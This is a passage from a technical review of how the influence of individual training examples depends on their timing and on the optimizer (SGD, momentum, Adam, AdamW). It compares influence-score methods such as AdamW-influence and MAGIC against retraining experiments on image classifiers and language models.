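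Wang and colleagues obtain an error bound that does not grow with the length of training. They assume a learning rate proportional to 1/√(Tt) at step t of T, and a curvature that falls at least as fast as 1/√t. But under those assumptions, the effect of a single exposure shrinks in proportion to 1/√T while the bound stays fixed, so in a long enough run the permitted error is again larger than the effect.

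The evidence for the formula therefore comes from experiments. Hara and colleagues removed each of 200 training examples in turn from small training runs and compared the actual changes in validation loss with the formula's estimates. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.93 to 0.95 for logistic regression on three datasets, but only 0.45 to 0.75 for a network with two layers of eight units.

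### How far one example can push two runs apart

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds the effect of an example without approximating it. The paper compares two otherwise identical runs on datasets that differ in one example, to show that SGD is stable. Stable here means that replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any test item only slightly. The proof follows the same gap between runs as the formula does, but bounds its size in the worst case. It assumes that no gradient is longer than some constant L and that the curvature never exceeds β in size.

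An update on the differing example can widen the gap by at most 2ηL. If the loss is convex and η is at most 2/β, no other update can widen it, so the worst-case effect of an exposure depends on its learning rate and not on how much training follows. If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least γ, and η is at most 1/β, each later update on a shared example multiplies the gap by at most 1−ηγ. The effect of each exposure then shrinks as training continues, and the total effect of all exposures stays bounded however long training lasts.

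Without convexity, early exposures have the larger worst-case effect instead, because each update could widen the gap between the two runs by a factor of 1+ηβ. Hardt and colleagues assume that the learning rate at step t is at most c/t, so a gap that opens at step t could grow by a factor of about (T/t)^{βc} by step T. If βc = 1, the bound for an exposure at step 10 is a hundred times the bound for one at step 100, because the limits on the learning rate and on later growth are each ten times higher. Hardt and colleagues still get a useful result for the average run, because a randomly placed example is unlikely to come that early. The two runs are identical until they first reach the differing example, and the chance of reaching it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n for a dataset of n examples.

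They also tested the effect of timing by training AlexNet, an image classifier, on ImageNet. They compared two runs that differed in one example, substituted at either the start or the end of each epoch. The runs' parameters diverged considerably less when the substitution came at the end, which supports the idea that early differences can grow in a real network. However, they measured the distance between parameters, which could grow without a proportional change in the model's behaviour. The distance also grew less than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so the theory's worst case greatly overstates the growth they observed.

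Deep networks only partly meet these assumptions. Clipping caps the length of each gradient, which provides something like the constant L. But network losses are not convex, their curvature has no fixed limit over all possible parameters, and many training runs do not use a 1/t schedule. Hardt and colleagues used constant learning rates on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

Weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero during training, makes fading more likely. At strength μ, it adds μ to the curvature in every direction, so even updates on unrelated data shrink an earlier effect. With μ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, twenty such updates leave 82% of it. Hardt and colleagues show that their growth factor becomes 1+η(β−μ), which guarantees shrinkage only if μ exceeds the largest curvature, β.

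### Why early examples can be harder to detect

An example's effect on the parameters can persist while becoming harder to detect. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) studies this for differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's record. In the paper's version of SGD, training makes a single pass through n records, and each update uses one record and adds Gaussian noise to the gradient. Outsiders see only the final model.

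Changing the record at step t shifts the parameters by at most 2ηL. Suppose that none of the later updates shrinks this gap. By the end, n+1−t rounds of noise have accumulated on top of it, each with variance η²σ² per parameter. Feldman and colleagues measure how easily an observer could tell the two cases apart with the Rényi divergence of order α, which for two equally spread Gaussians is α times the squared gap divided by twice the variance. This comes to

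2αL² / (σ²(n+1−t))

This value is provably an upper bound for any sequence of updates that never widen the gap, which includes gradient steps on a smooth convex loss with η at most 2/β. With 1,000 records, the bound for the first is a thousandth of the bound for the last. The order doesn't need to be random or secret.

In the worst case for this bound, the early record still shifts the average final parameters by the full 2ηL. The privacy gain comes from the noise that hides this shift, so the theorem does not show that early data lose their influence. If the loss is strongly convex, the shift also shrinks, and *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) finds that the protection then improves exponentially with further steps. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) extends the method to randomly chosen updates, which is necessary for analyzing randomly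 drawn batches.

Ordinary training of a deep network meets neither main condition, since its loss is not convex and it adds no such noise. Publishing intermediate checkpoints would also break the guarantee, because someone could examine a model saved soon after it trained on a record, before much noise had built up.

### Running the batches backwards

If late exposures dominate at a constant learning rate, the model should keep changing for as long as new batches arrive. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) examine the opposite case, in which the newest batch has the least influence, in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*. Their procedure, backward SGD, returns to the initial parameters whenever a batch arrives and applies all the batches received so far, from newest to oldest.

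Backward SGD provably converges to a single point if every update multiplies the distance between any two sets of parameters by at most some common factor k < 1, and if there is a starting point that no update moves more than a fixed distance. It applies each new batch first, so n−1 shrinking updates follow and the batch's effect falls at least as fast as kⁿ. Ordinary SGD need not converge under the same conditions, because it applies each new batch last, with no later updates to reduce its effect. Reversing the order doesn't produce better models on average, because the points that backward SGD reaches have the same probability distribution as the models that ordinary SGD keeps moving between.

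Dherin and colleagues call this shrinkage assumption too restrictive for deep learning in general, though they offer a more abstract version of the theorem for non-convex losses. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 image classifier trained with a constant learning rate and batches of eight had a steadier training loss over 2,000 steps with backward SGD than with ordinary SGD. The backward run required about two million updates because step n applies n batches. On a smaller network, they restarted the backward procedure from the parameters it had reached at step 1,000. It settled again, but at a different test accuracy, while ordinary SGD moved back and forth between the two levels.

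These results suggest that adding one batch at the beginning of a run soon stops having much effect on a network's performance. In the AlexNet experiment, early substitutions pushed the parameters further apart than late ones did. Both findings can hold because the backward-SGD experiments measured loss and accuracy, and two networks with quite different parameters can perform equally well. An early exposure could therefore have a lasting effect on which parameters a run reaches but make little difference to the average test loss.

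## How momentum and Adam carry an example's effect forward

Under plain SGD, a gradient moves the parameters only at its own step, and any later effect comes from the changed parameters. Momentum and Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so part of an example's gradient carries over and can keep moving the parameters while the network trains on other data. To predict the effect of deleting an exposure, we have to track how the deletion changes these averages as well as the parameters.

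### Momentum

SGD with momentum keeps a buffer m, which starts at zero. Each update shrinks the buffer, adds the new batch's gradient g, and moves the parameters against the total:

m ← βm + g

θ ← θ − ηm

With momentum, a gradient g changes the parameters by −ηg at its own step, by −ηβg at the next, by −ηβ²g at the one after that, and so on, where η is the learning rate and β is the momentum coefficient. These changes add up to −ηg/(1−β), which is ten times the first change at the common setting β = 0.9. An example in the last update of a run contributes only the first change. At β = 0.9, the sum takes 22 updates to reach 90% of its total, so gradients from the last twenty or so updates have less direct effect than the same gradients would have had earlier.

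Momentum also changes what happens when two neighbouring updates trade places. To first order in η, A and B have the same gradients in either order, g_A and g_B. In "A then B", A's gradient has made two pushes by the end of the second update and B's has made one. In "B then A" it is the other way round. The difference is

**θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ ηβ(g_B − g_A)**

With momentum, swapping two consecutive examples, A and B, immediately creates a parameter gap proportional to η, while the order commutator that governs swaps under plain SGD has a factor of η². But the swap also makes the momentum buffers differ by (1−β)(g_B − g_A), and this difference shrinks the parameter gap over the following updates. After k more updates at the same learning rate, the first-order gap is ηβᵏ⁺¹(g_B − g_A), which approaches zero as k grows. It persists only if training stops soon after the swap or, to a smaller extent,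 if the learning rate is changing.

The one-parameter example shows both stages. With η = 0.01, β = 0.9 and an empty buffer, θ is 0.0189 right after "A then B" and 0.01 right after "B then A". The difference is 0.0089, compared with −0.0001 under plain SGD. If all later batches have zero gradient, the buffers decay to zero and the two runs end at 0.099 and 0.1. The final difference of −0.001 has the sign that the commutator predicts. It is ten times as large as under plain SGD because each gradient, including the change caused by the other example's first step, eventually moves θ ten times as far.

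### Adam's two averages

Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps a second average that tracks squared gradients. It uses this average to give each parameter its own step size. At update t, each parameter follows

m ← β₁m + (1−β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1−β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1−β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1−β₂ᵗ) correct for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A gradient's contribution to m halves about every 7 steps at β₁ = 0.9. The contribution of its square to v halves about every 14 steps at β₂ = 0.95, and about every 693 steps at β₂ = 0.999, the default Kingma and Ba recommend.

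At the first update, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by η (ignoring ε), whatever the gradient's size. Suppose the first batch has 64 examples, and deleting one changes the average gradient without flipping its sign for any parameter. The first update is then the same with or without that example. But the deletion still changes m and v, so its effect on the parameters begins at the second update, which uses other data.

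An unusually large gradient can also slow learning from later batches. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, and one batch then has a gradient of 10. With β₂ = 0.999, v rises from 1 to about 1.1, which makes the next updates about 5% smaller. This reduction fades slowly, so if the later gradients all stay at 1, the parameter moves nearly 50η less in total. The large gradient itself moves the parameter only about 9.5η, summed over all steps. If the later gradients vary in direction, most of the lost movement cancels out. With β₂ = 0.95, the next updates shrink by 59%, but most of the effect disappears within a hundred steps.

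With Adam, the first exposure to a rare feature can move the parameters further than the second, even if the gradient is the same. Kingma and Ba note that when a parameter's gradient has been zero at every previous step, a single update can be as large as η(1−β₁)/√(1−β₂), or about 3.2η with the default settings. Late in training, one such gradient moves the parameter by about 32η in total, because m carries it into later updates. If an identical gradient arrives 100 steps later, v still contains most of the first one's square, so the second gradient moves the parameter by only about 23η in total.

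An order predictor designed for plain SGD doesn't account for any of these effects, which may help explain why Sweeney's predictor did little better than chance with AdamW.

### Weight decay

AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed, adds weight decay as a separate part of each update. In the form that common software libraries use, the last line of the update becomes

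θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where λ is the strength of the decay. (Loshchilov and Hutter's own version does not multiply λ by the base learning rate.) If the decay were instead part of the loss, Adam would divide it by √v̂ as well, and parameters with large gradients would decay more slowly. In AdamW, every parameter shrinks at the same rate.

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, show that weight decay in AdamW makes the parameters a moving average of past updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 steps, after which 37% of an update remains. In their experiments on image classifiers and a small language model, the best timescale stayed roughly constant when measured in epochs, so a well-tuned run on a larger dataset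 retains old updates for more steps.

When the learning rate varies, an update's final weight depends on the whole schedule. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) work out these weights in *Straight to Zero*. The weights follow the same rule as those in the earlier example of estimating a mean, with ηλ in place of η. After 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, 5% of the first update would remain, compared with 22% if the learning rate fell linearly from 0.0003 to zero over the same number of steps.

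Bergsma and colleagues point out that this calculation ignores how each update depends on the current parameters. The timescale therefore does not measure how long an example's influence lasts. Later data could cancel an early update long before weight decay shrinks it away, or the update could change later gradients enough to have an effect after its own contribution has faded.

### Following a deletion through AdamW

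*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the SGD formula for a single exposure and extends it to AdamW. The SGD formula only has to track how deleting the example shifts the parameters. Under AdamW, the deletion also changes m and v, which a shift in the parameters alone cannot reproduce. The size of the change also depends on the other gradients in the batch, because v contains the square of the whole batch's gradient.

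The state to follow therefore has three parts, θ, m and v, which Ilyas and Engstrom also treat as the state of a run with Adam. Deng and colleagues calculate how a small reduction in the example's weight changes each part, and use the result to estimate the effect of full deletion. If the example's gradient is g_z and its batch has |B| examples, deletion changes the batch gradient by −g_z/|B|. The first changes in the averages are

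δm = −(1−β₁) g_z/|B|

δv ≈ −2(1−β₂) g g_z/|B|

The product g g_z is positive for parameters where the example's gradient has the same sign as the batch gradient. Deleting the example then lowers v, which makes later steps larger. If the signs differ, deletion raises v and makes later steps smaller.

At every later step, the gradients of the two runs differ by about Hδθ, as they do under SGD. The changes then follow

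δm ← β₁δm + (1−β₁)Hδθ

δv ← β₂δv + 2(1−β₂) g (Hδθ)

δθ ← (1−ηλ)δθ − η [ δm̂/√v̂ − m̂ δv̂/(2v̂^{3/2}) ]

with ε left out for simplicity. The hats again mark the corrections for starting at zero. Apart from Hδθ, which multiplies a matrix by a vector, each line applies to one parameter at a time. In the last line, the first term is weight decay, the second comes from the changed average gradient, and the third comes from the changed step size. At the very first update, the second and third terms cancel exactly, as they should when the step has a fixed size.

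Deng and colleagues call the resulting score AdamW-influence. They compute it for every exposure in one backward pass through the run, approximating each Hessian with products of the examples' gradients, as Wang, Song and colleagues do for SGD. Tracking three quantities instead of one roughly triples the computation and working memory. For most of the networks, they reduce both by tracking only a random subset of the parameters, and for the language models they average the scores over ten such subsets.

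### Comparison with real deletions

To test the scores, Deng and colleagues retrained each model with one exposure left out and everything else unchanged. They did this for 200 randomly chosen examples on small image classifiers and 50 on language models, then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss. All the models in the table used AdamW.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
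|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

AdamW-influence did better in every setting but was not always accurate enough to be useful. Its largest relative improvement, from 0.02 to 0.09, left a ranking only slightly better than chance.

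The advantage comes from matching the formula to the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula reached a correlation of 0.71, while AdamW-influence reached only 0.05.

The optimizer may also change which examples matter. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated each example's Shapley value, which is its average contribution when added to different subsets of the data. They estimated these values by retraining, using the same dataset and model with SGD and again with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06, although sampling noise in either set would also lower this figure. Their own scoring method for Adam holds the optimizer state fixed at each step and adds up the immediate effects, so it does not measure an example's later effects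 through Adam's running averages.

### Why early exposures are harder to score

Once the formula matches the optimizer, most of the remaining error comes from assuming that the final parameters change in proportion to the example's weight. Deng and colleagues find that this error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. Each remaining step adds some error, and larger steps add more.

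On the MNIST networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch came very near the end of training, at all three learning rates tested. The rankings were worse for earlier batches, so some of the apparent difference in influence between early and late exposures could be due to error in the early scores.

The GPT-2 results show a similar pattern. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and text blocks of 256 tokens, doubling the training blocks from 512 to 1,024 doubled the updates from 48 to 96, and the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

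All these runs are tiny compared with ordinary language-model training. The Llama run used 512 examples in batches of eight, or 64 updates. Its learning rate was set to rise over the first 100 steps, so with these settings it never reached the value in the table. The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the scores would be over many thousands of updates.

Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. The estimate sums, over the remaining steps, a quantity that grows with the learning rate and with the square of the predicted change in parameters. On the two MNIST networks, its rank correlation with the actual error in the predicted parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. It could help identify scores too unreliable to use.

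### Choosing training data

These errors affect how far ahead a developer should look when using influence scores to choose data. In online selection, the developer draws a pool of candidate examples at each step, scores them, and trains only on the best. Deng and colleagues score each candidate by its predicted effect on validation loss K steps later. A larger K captures more of the delayed effects but accumulates more error. Offline selection uses scores from a complete run, then retrains from scratch on the chosen examples.

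Online selection with AdamW-influence beat online selection with the SGD formula in all four settings tested, and it matched or beat offline selection. For Llama 3.2-1B on the Tulu 3 instruction dataset, keeping half the candidates gave a perplexity of 1.89 with online AdamW-influence, 1.96 with the offline version and 2.03 with the online SGD formula. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On the fully connected MNIST network, the best horizon K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001, and 25, the longest horizon tested, at 0.0001.

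They conclude that developers should match the score to the optimizer and tune K together with the learning rate, and that a small to moderate K is usually reliable. They add that offline selection can still be competitive when the learning rate is low, the run is short or the model is in late-stage fine-tuning. The comparison between online and offline selection changes more than the horizon, because online scores use the model's current parameters, while offline scores come from a different run on all the data.

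But matching the scores to the optimizer doesn't always select the best data. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) compared five optimizers while training language models with 124 million and 720 million parameters. When they trained with Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalises each matrix of updates, scores based on AdamW's scaling selected better data than scores based on Muon's own. They argue that selection helps more when scores differ more between candidates, and that Muon's scaling reduces these differences. Their scores cover only the next update, with the optimizer state held fixed, so the experiment doesn't test whether matching the optimizer matters over more than one update.

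## Computed influence scores tested by retraining

The language-model runs that Deng and colleagues used to check their scores lasted about a hundred updates at most. Pretraining runs last tens of thousands or more, and claims about early and late data usually concern runs of that length. Several groups have computed scores over longer runs, and some have checked them by retraining.

### What a retraining test measures

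These tests keep the initialisation and data order fixed, as in single-model attribution. The experimenter computes a score for each example, repeats the run without some of the data, and compares the change in test loss with the change predicted from the scores. The result doesn't show what would happen with a different initialisation or order.

A single example usually changes a large model very little, so most tests remove a random subset, often 1% of the data, and retrain the model. The predicted effect is the sum of the removed examples' scores. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes across many subsets, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

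A method can have a high LDS and still misjudge how much early examples matter on average. Suppose it overstates the influence of every early example by the same amount, which is small compared with the differences between individual examples. Each random subset contains roughly the same share of early examples, so the error shifts all the predictions about equally and hardly changes their ranking. To test whether early data matter more on average, an experimenter would have to remove data from chosen steps only.

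### Three phases in a language model's training

Wang and colleagues computed influence scores for the training of Pythia-410M, a language model, on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used the SGD formula for single-exposure removal and averaged the scores within each batch. Influence on the final model was very high for a brief opening phase, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. GPT-2 showed the same three phases when trained on the same data and when trained for three epochs on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

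Wang and colleagues explain this by the size of the gradients and by how much later updates cancel an exposure's effect. Gradients were largest in roughly the first 2,000 steps, so exposures in that period had large initial effects. The gradients then shrank quickly. In Wang and colleagues' approximation, small gradients imply low curvature, so later updates cancelled less of the early effects than they would have if the gradients had stayed large. After the opening phase, gradients changed much more slowly, and exposures differed mainly in how much training followed them. Exposures in the middle were followed by many more updates that could cancel their effects than exposures near the end.

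The curve shows each batch's score divided by its learning rate, so it differs from the effect of deleting the batch. The learning rate rose during the first 2,000 steps, when the gradients were largest, and then fell on a cosine schedule. If the initial rise was linear from zero, the batch at step 20 had 1% of the peak rate, so the division multiplies its score by 100 relative to a batch at the peak. Without the division, the earliest batches would have much lower scores, and the curve's late rise would be weaker too.

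Wang and colleagues checked their scores by retraining small networks with plain SGD on a tenth of MNIST, but did not check the Pythia scores this way. For each of 100 random images, they retrained without the image either in the last epoch only or in every epoch. On a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between scores and actual effects was 0.82 for the last epoch and 0.68 for all epochs. The last-epoch test gives little evidence of how accurate the scores are for early exposures. The Pythia run also used AdamW, and the SGD formula did considerably worse with AdamW in tests by Deng and colleagues.

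A data-selection experiment indirectly supports the three phases. At each step, Wang and colleagues drew twice as many candidate examples as they needed and trained Pythia-410M on the half whose gradients were most similar in direction to the gradient on validation data. Selecting only in the opening phase, which covered less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting throughout. Selecting in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave 96% of the full improvement, so selection in between added little. However, the selection rule did not use the influence scores. It might also be better at finding useful data at some stages of training than at others, which could produce the same result.

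The late rise does not appear in every run. When Wang and colleagues continued training an already pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, influence did not increase towards the end. It did when they trained the same model for three epochs on WikiText-103, and they suspect that overfitting on this small dataset caused the increase.

The phases can also change which example ranks highest. In one case, the test item was an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game. After one epoch of training GPT-2, a passage about war history had a higher computed influence on the test item than the copied passage. The copied passage ranked first only after the second and third epochs. Wang and colleagues explain that the model first saw it during the low-influence phase.

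### Exact derivatives through a whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through the training run from the test loss. Hara and colleagues do the same for SGD, but MAGIC also handles optimizers such as Adam. It gives the exact derivative of the final test loss with respect to each example's weight in training, because it does not approximate the curvature. At each step, it keeps a vector that describes how a small change in the training state at that point would affect the final test loss. It then combines this vector with the examples' gradients to score each exposure.

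*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that reduces the storage such a backward pass needs by saving only a few training states and recomputing the others. For a run of T steps, memory grows with log T and computation with T + T log T. In practice, scoring the training data for one test item takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each further test item needs another pass.

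Only the derivative is exact. Like the other scores, MAGIC still predicts a deletion by assuming a straight-line response to the example's weight.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested these predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method they tried. They also trained a small set of parameters added to Gemma-2B, a language model, on about 300,000 instruction examples. There the LDS was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right absolute size. They became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, as expected from a straight-line approximation. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the older methods try to predict the average over many runs and this test holds one run fixed.

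Later tests found similar accuracy. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) repeated a GPT-2 fine-tuning experiment from the original paper, using 400 retrained models, and obtained a comparable LDS. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tested exact scores on a ResNet-9 run of 2,000 updates. The LDS was 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed and 0.78 when 5% was removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned for 256 updates, the LDS was above 0.99 at both percentages.

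These tests removed each example from every epoch, so they check the sum of its exposure scores. Errors in the separate scores for early and late exposures could cancel in that sum.

### Why training has to be smooth

MAGIC is accurate only if a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom call training with this property smooth. When training is smooth, lowering an example's weight by 2% should change the test loss by about twice as much as lowering it by 1%. Without smoothness, the derivative is accurate only for tiny changes in weight and is of little use for predicting the effect of deleting an example. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that for these no method that adds up individual scores can predict the effects of deletions well.

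Adam can break smoothness because it divides by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. At v = 10⁻¹², the slope is 500,000. Replacing √v with √(v + 10⁻⁶), known as damping, keeps the slope at or below 500. Damping also alters the training run, because parameters with very small gradients take smaller steps.

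Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and begin scoring from the resulting model. Ilyas and Engstrom found that this was enough to make training smooth, but the data from those first steps gets no scores. Their language-model tests and the one by Chen and colleagues started from fully pretrained models, so they provide no evidence about the start of pretraining, where Wang and colleagues found the highest scores.

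### A full pretraining run

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single arithmetic facts, verbal procedures and code traces. Some training problems required multiplying and then adding, while the 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

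A full run of the model with 86 million parameters took 30,518 updates. As the backward pass moved towards the start of training, the vector it carried grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, this compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵², but ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers overflow at about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite.

Lee and colleagues then clipped the vector (limited its length) during the backward pass, which left the trained model unchanged. All scores became finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another, and neither value differed significantly from chance. Each was based on 12 subsets, too few to rule out a moderate correlation but enough to rule out one as high as MAGIC achieved elsewhere.

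Clipped scores are no longer exact derivatives. Whenever clipping shortens the vector, it also shrinks the scores of all earlier exposures, which distorts the comparison between early and late data. A number format with a wider range would probably not help. The largest finite score before clipping was 5.5 × 10³⁰, and no deletion could change the test loss by nearly that much, so the true response to a deletion must depart from the derivative's linear prediction almost immediately.

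### Short windows of training

Scores were much more accurate over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training from saved checkpoints on further blocks of 512 tokens and scored only the new updates. The table gives the results for four windows of 100 updates on a model with 152 million parameters. Each result is based on 48 random removals of 1% of the blocks.

| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range across eight test items |
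|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A comparison method scored blocks by how well their gradients matched the test item's gradient at the starting checkpoint, ignoring the updates that followed. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 in the six windows where it was tried. Accounting for the later updates therefore matters even over 100 steps or fewer.

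From the first window to the last, the typical change in test loss from removing 1% of the blocks fell by a factor of 44. The test loss fell by a factor of about 600, so the effect rose from 0.08% to 1.1% of the remaining loss. Early data therefore mattered more in absolute terms but less as a share of the remaining loss.

Results for the smaller model varied more. Windows of 100 updates had an LDS between 0.57 and 0.94, a window of 200 updates had 0.28, and one of 400 had −0.08. Lee and colleagues list 256 blocks per batch for all three lengths, but they warn that batch size and the number of updates vary together across their experiments. For example, windows with 512 blocks per batch had an LDS of 0.97 to 0.99 but lasted only 25 updates. A window with 64 blocks per batch had an LDS of 0.08. Lee and colleagues did not run the smaller model for 100 updates with 512 blocks per batch, which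 would have helped separate the two factors.

Scores that are accurate within a window do not give an example's influence on the finished model, because test loss is measured after the window's last update. The windows also differ from the original training. The larger model's original run used batches of 64 and a falling learning rate, while its windows used batches of 512, a nearly constant learning rate and two passes over the new blocks.

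Earlier data can also have large effects that the window scores leave out. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 updates on arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. For both models, scores for a window within the arithmetic phase matched retraining with an LDS above 0.99, but those scores cover only the effect of the arithmetic data, not that of the pretraining text.

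### What carries over to another run

Lee and colleagues also trained on identical blocks with a different batch size, optimizer or amount of damping. The rankings of individual blocks correlated at between −0.01 and 0.09 across these runs, and between 0.00 and 0.08 across random seeds. The most influential 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Timing alone cannot explain why the rankings differ, because changing only the optimizer or the damping leaves every block at the same step.

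Patterns by type of data did carry over. While the model was learning the skill, worked examples and single facts were about two to three times as common as expected among the most helpful 5% of blocks. They were similarly common among the most harmful 5%, and their average effect was close to zero. Web text was less than a quarter as common as expected in both groups. A high share therefore means that individual blocks of that type had large effects, helpful or harmful, not that the type was useful overall.

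To measure usefulness, Lee and colleagues deleted each type entirely and continued training for eight epochs, with three seeds per type. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they deleted the same number of random blocks. It solved 126 without single facts, 139 without code traces and 144 without verbal procedures. Among these four, deleting the types that were most common among the helpful blocks also reduced the number of problems solved the most. Worked examples use the same format as the test problems, so they may matter partly because they teach the format.

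These patterns also changed during training. Worked examples were most overrepresented before the model could solve any test problems, while single facts were most overrepresented when it could solve about half. By the last window, web text had risen to about 80% of its expected share. In fully trained versions of the smaller model, web text became more common among the helpful blocks and worked examples became less common. Lee and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since the model had already seen all the arithmetic blocks in those windows but none of the web text.

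### Why exact scores worked in some runs and failed in others

The successful and unsuccessful tests differ in several ways at once.

| Model and test | Where scoring began | Updates | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, Ilyas and Engstrom | Random parameters | 600 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, Chen and colleagues | Random parameters | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 92M language model, Chen and colleagues | Pretrained model | 256 | 0.995 |
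| 152M language model, Lee and colleagues | Partly trained model | 100 | 0.86–0.99 |
| 86M language model, Lee and colleagues | Partly trained model | 400 | −0.08 |
| 86M language model, Lee and colleagues | Random parameters | 30,518 | 0.17–0.22 (clipped) |

Run length partly explains why the scores failed. The full pretraining run was 15 times as long as the longest successful one, and growth of 0.4% to 0.5% per step is harmless over 100 updates, where it compounds to a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6. Something else must also matter, because scores were accurate over 2,000 updates of ResNet-9 but failed over 400 updates of the 86M model.

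Starting from a partly trained model was not enough either. The 400-update window began after 2,755 training steps, far more than the few hundred that Ilyas and Engstrom found sufficient, and it also used damping.

One plausible explanation is that the 86M model was still learning quickly, while the language models in the successful fine-tuning tests had already finished pretraining. Small changes might grow faster in a model whose abilities are still forming. The optimizer could also matter, since the ResNet-9 runs used SGD with momentum, which does not divide by √v. Both explanations are conjecture, because none of these experiments varied run length, starting point and smoothness separately.

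A more direct test would repeat the 400-update window but lower the weight of the chosen blocks by 1% instead of deleting them. If the scores then matched the actual changes, the derivative would be correct and the earlier mismatch would come from the straight-line assumption. If they still didn't match, the cause would be numerical error or a run so sensitive that even a 1% change is too large for that assumption to hold.

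The failure over a full run also makes the three-phase curve for Pythia less certain. With small enough steps, the curvature approximation behind that curve can only shrink the effect of an earlier example, but the exact derivative grew in the run that Lee and colleagues studied. If the same happens in Pythia's training, the long phase of low influence could be partly an artifact of the approximation. Retraining Pythia with batches deleted from the beginning, middle and end of the run would test this directly.

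## How an example's effect changes with the model's stage of learning

An example's gradient depends on what the model has already learned, so training on it can lower the loss on another example at one stage and raise it at a different stage. Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every animal. The correct value is 3 for a dog and 1 for a sparrow, and the losses are ½(θ−3)² and ½(θ−1)². At θ = 0, the prediction is too low for both. An update on the dog with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.3 and lowers the sparrow's loss from 0.5 to 0.245. At θ = 2, the prediction is already too high for the sparrow, so an update on the dog, which moves θ to 2.1, raises the sparrow's loss from 0.5 to 0.605. Updates on the dog therefore reduce the sparrow's loss while the model is learning what the two animals have in common, and increase it afterwards.

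The conflict disappears if the model can distinguish dogs from sparrows. For example, it could have a second parameter φ, which it adds to the prediction for dogs and subtracts from the prediction for sparrows. An update on the dog then raises θ and φ equally, so the sparrow's prediction, θ−φ, stays the same.

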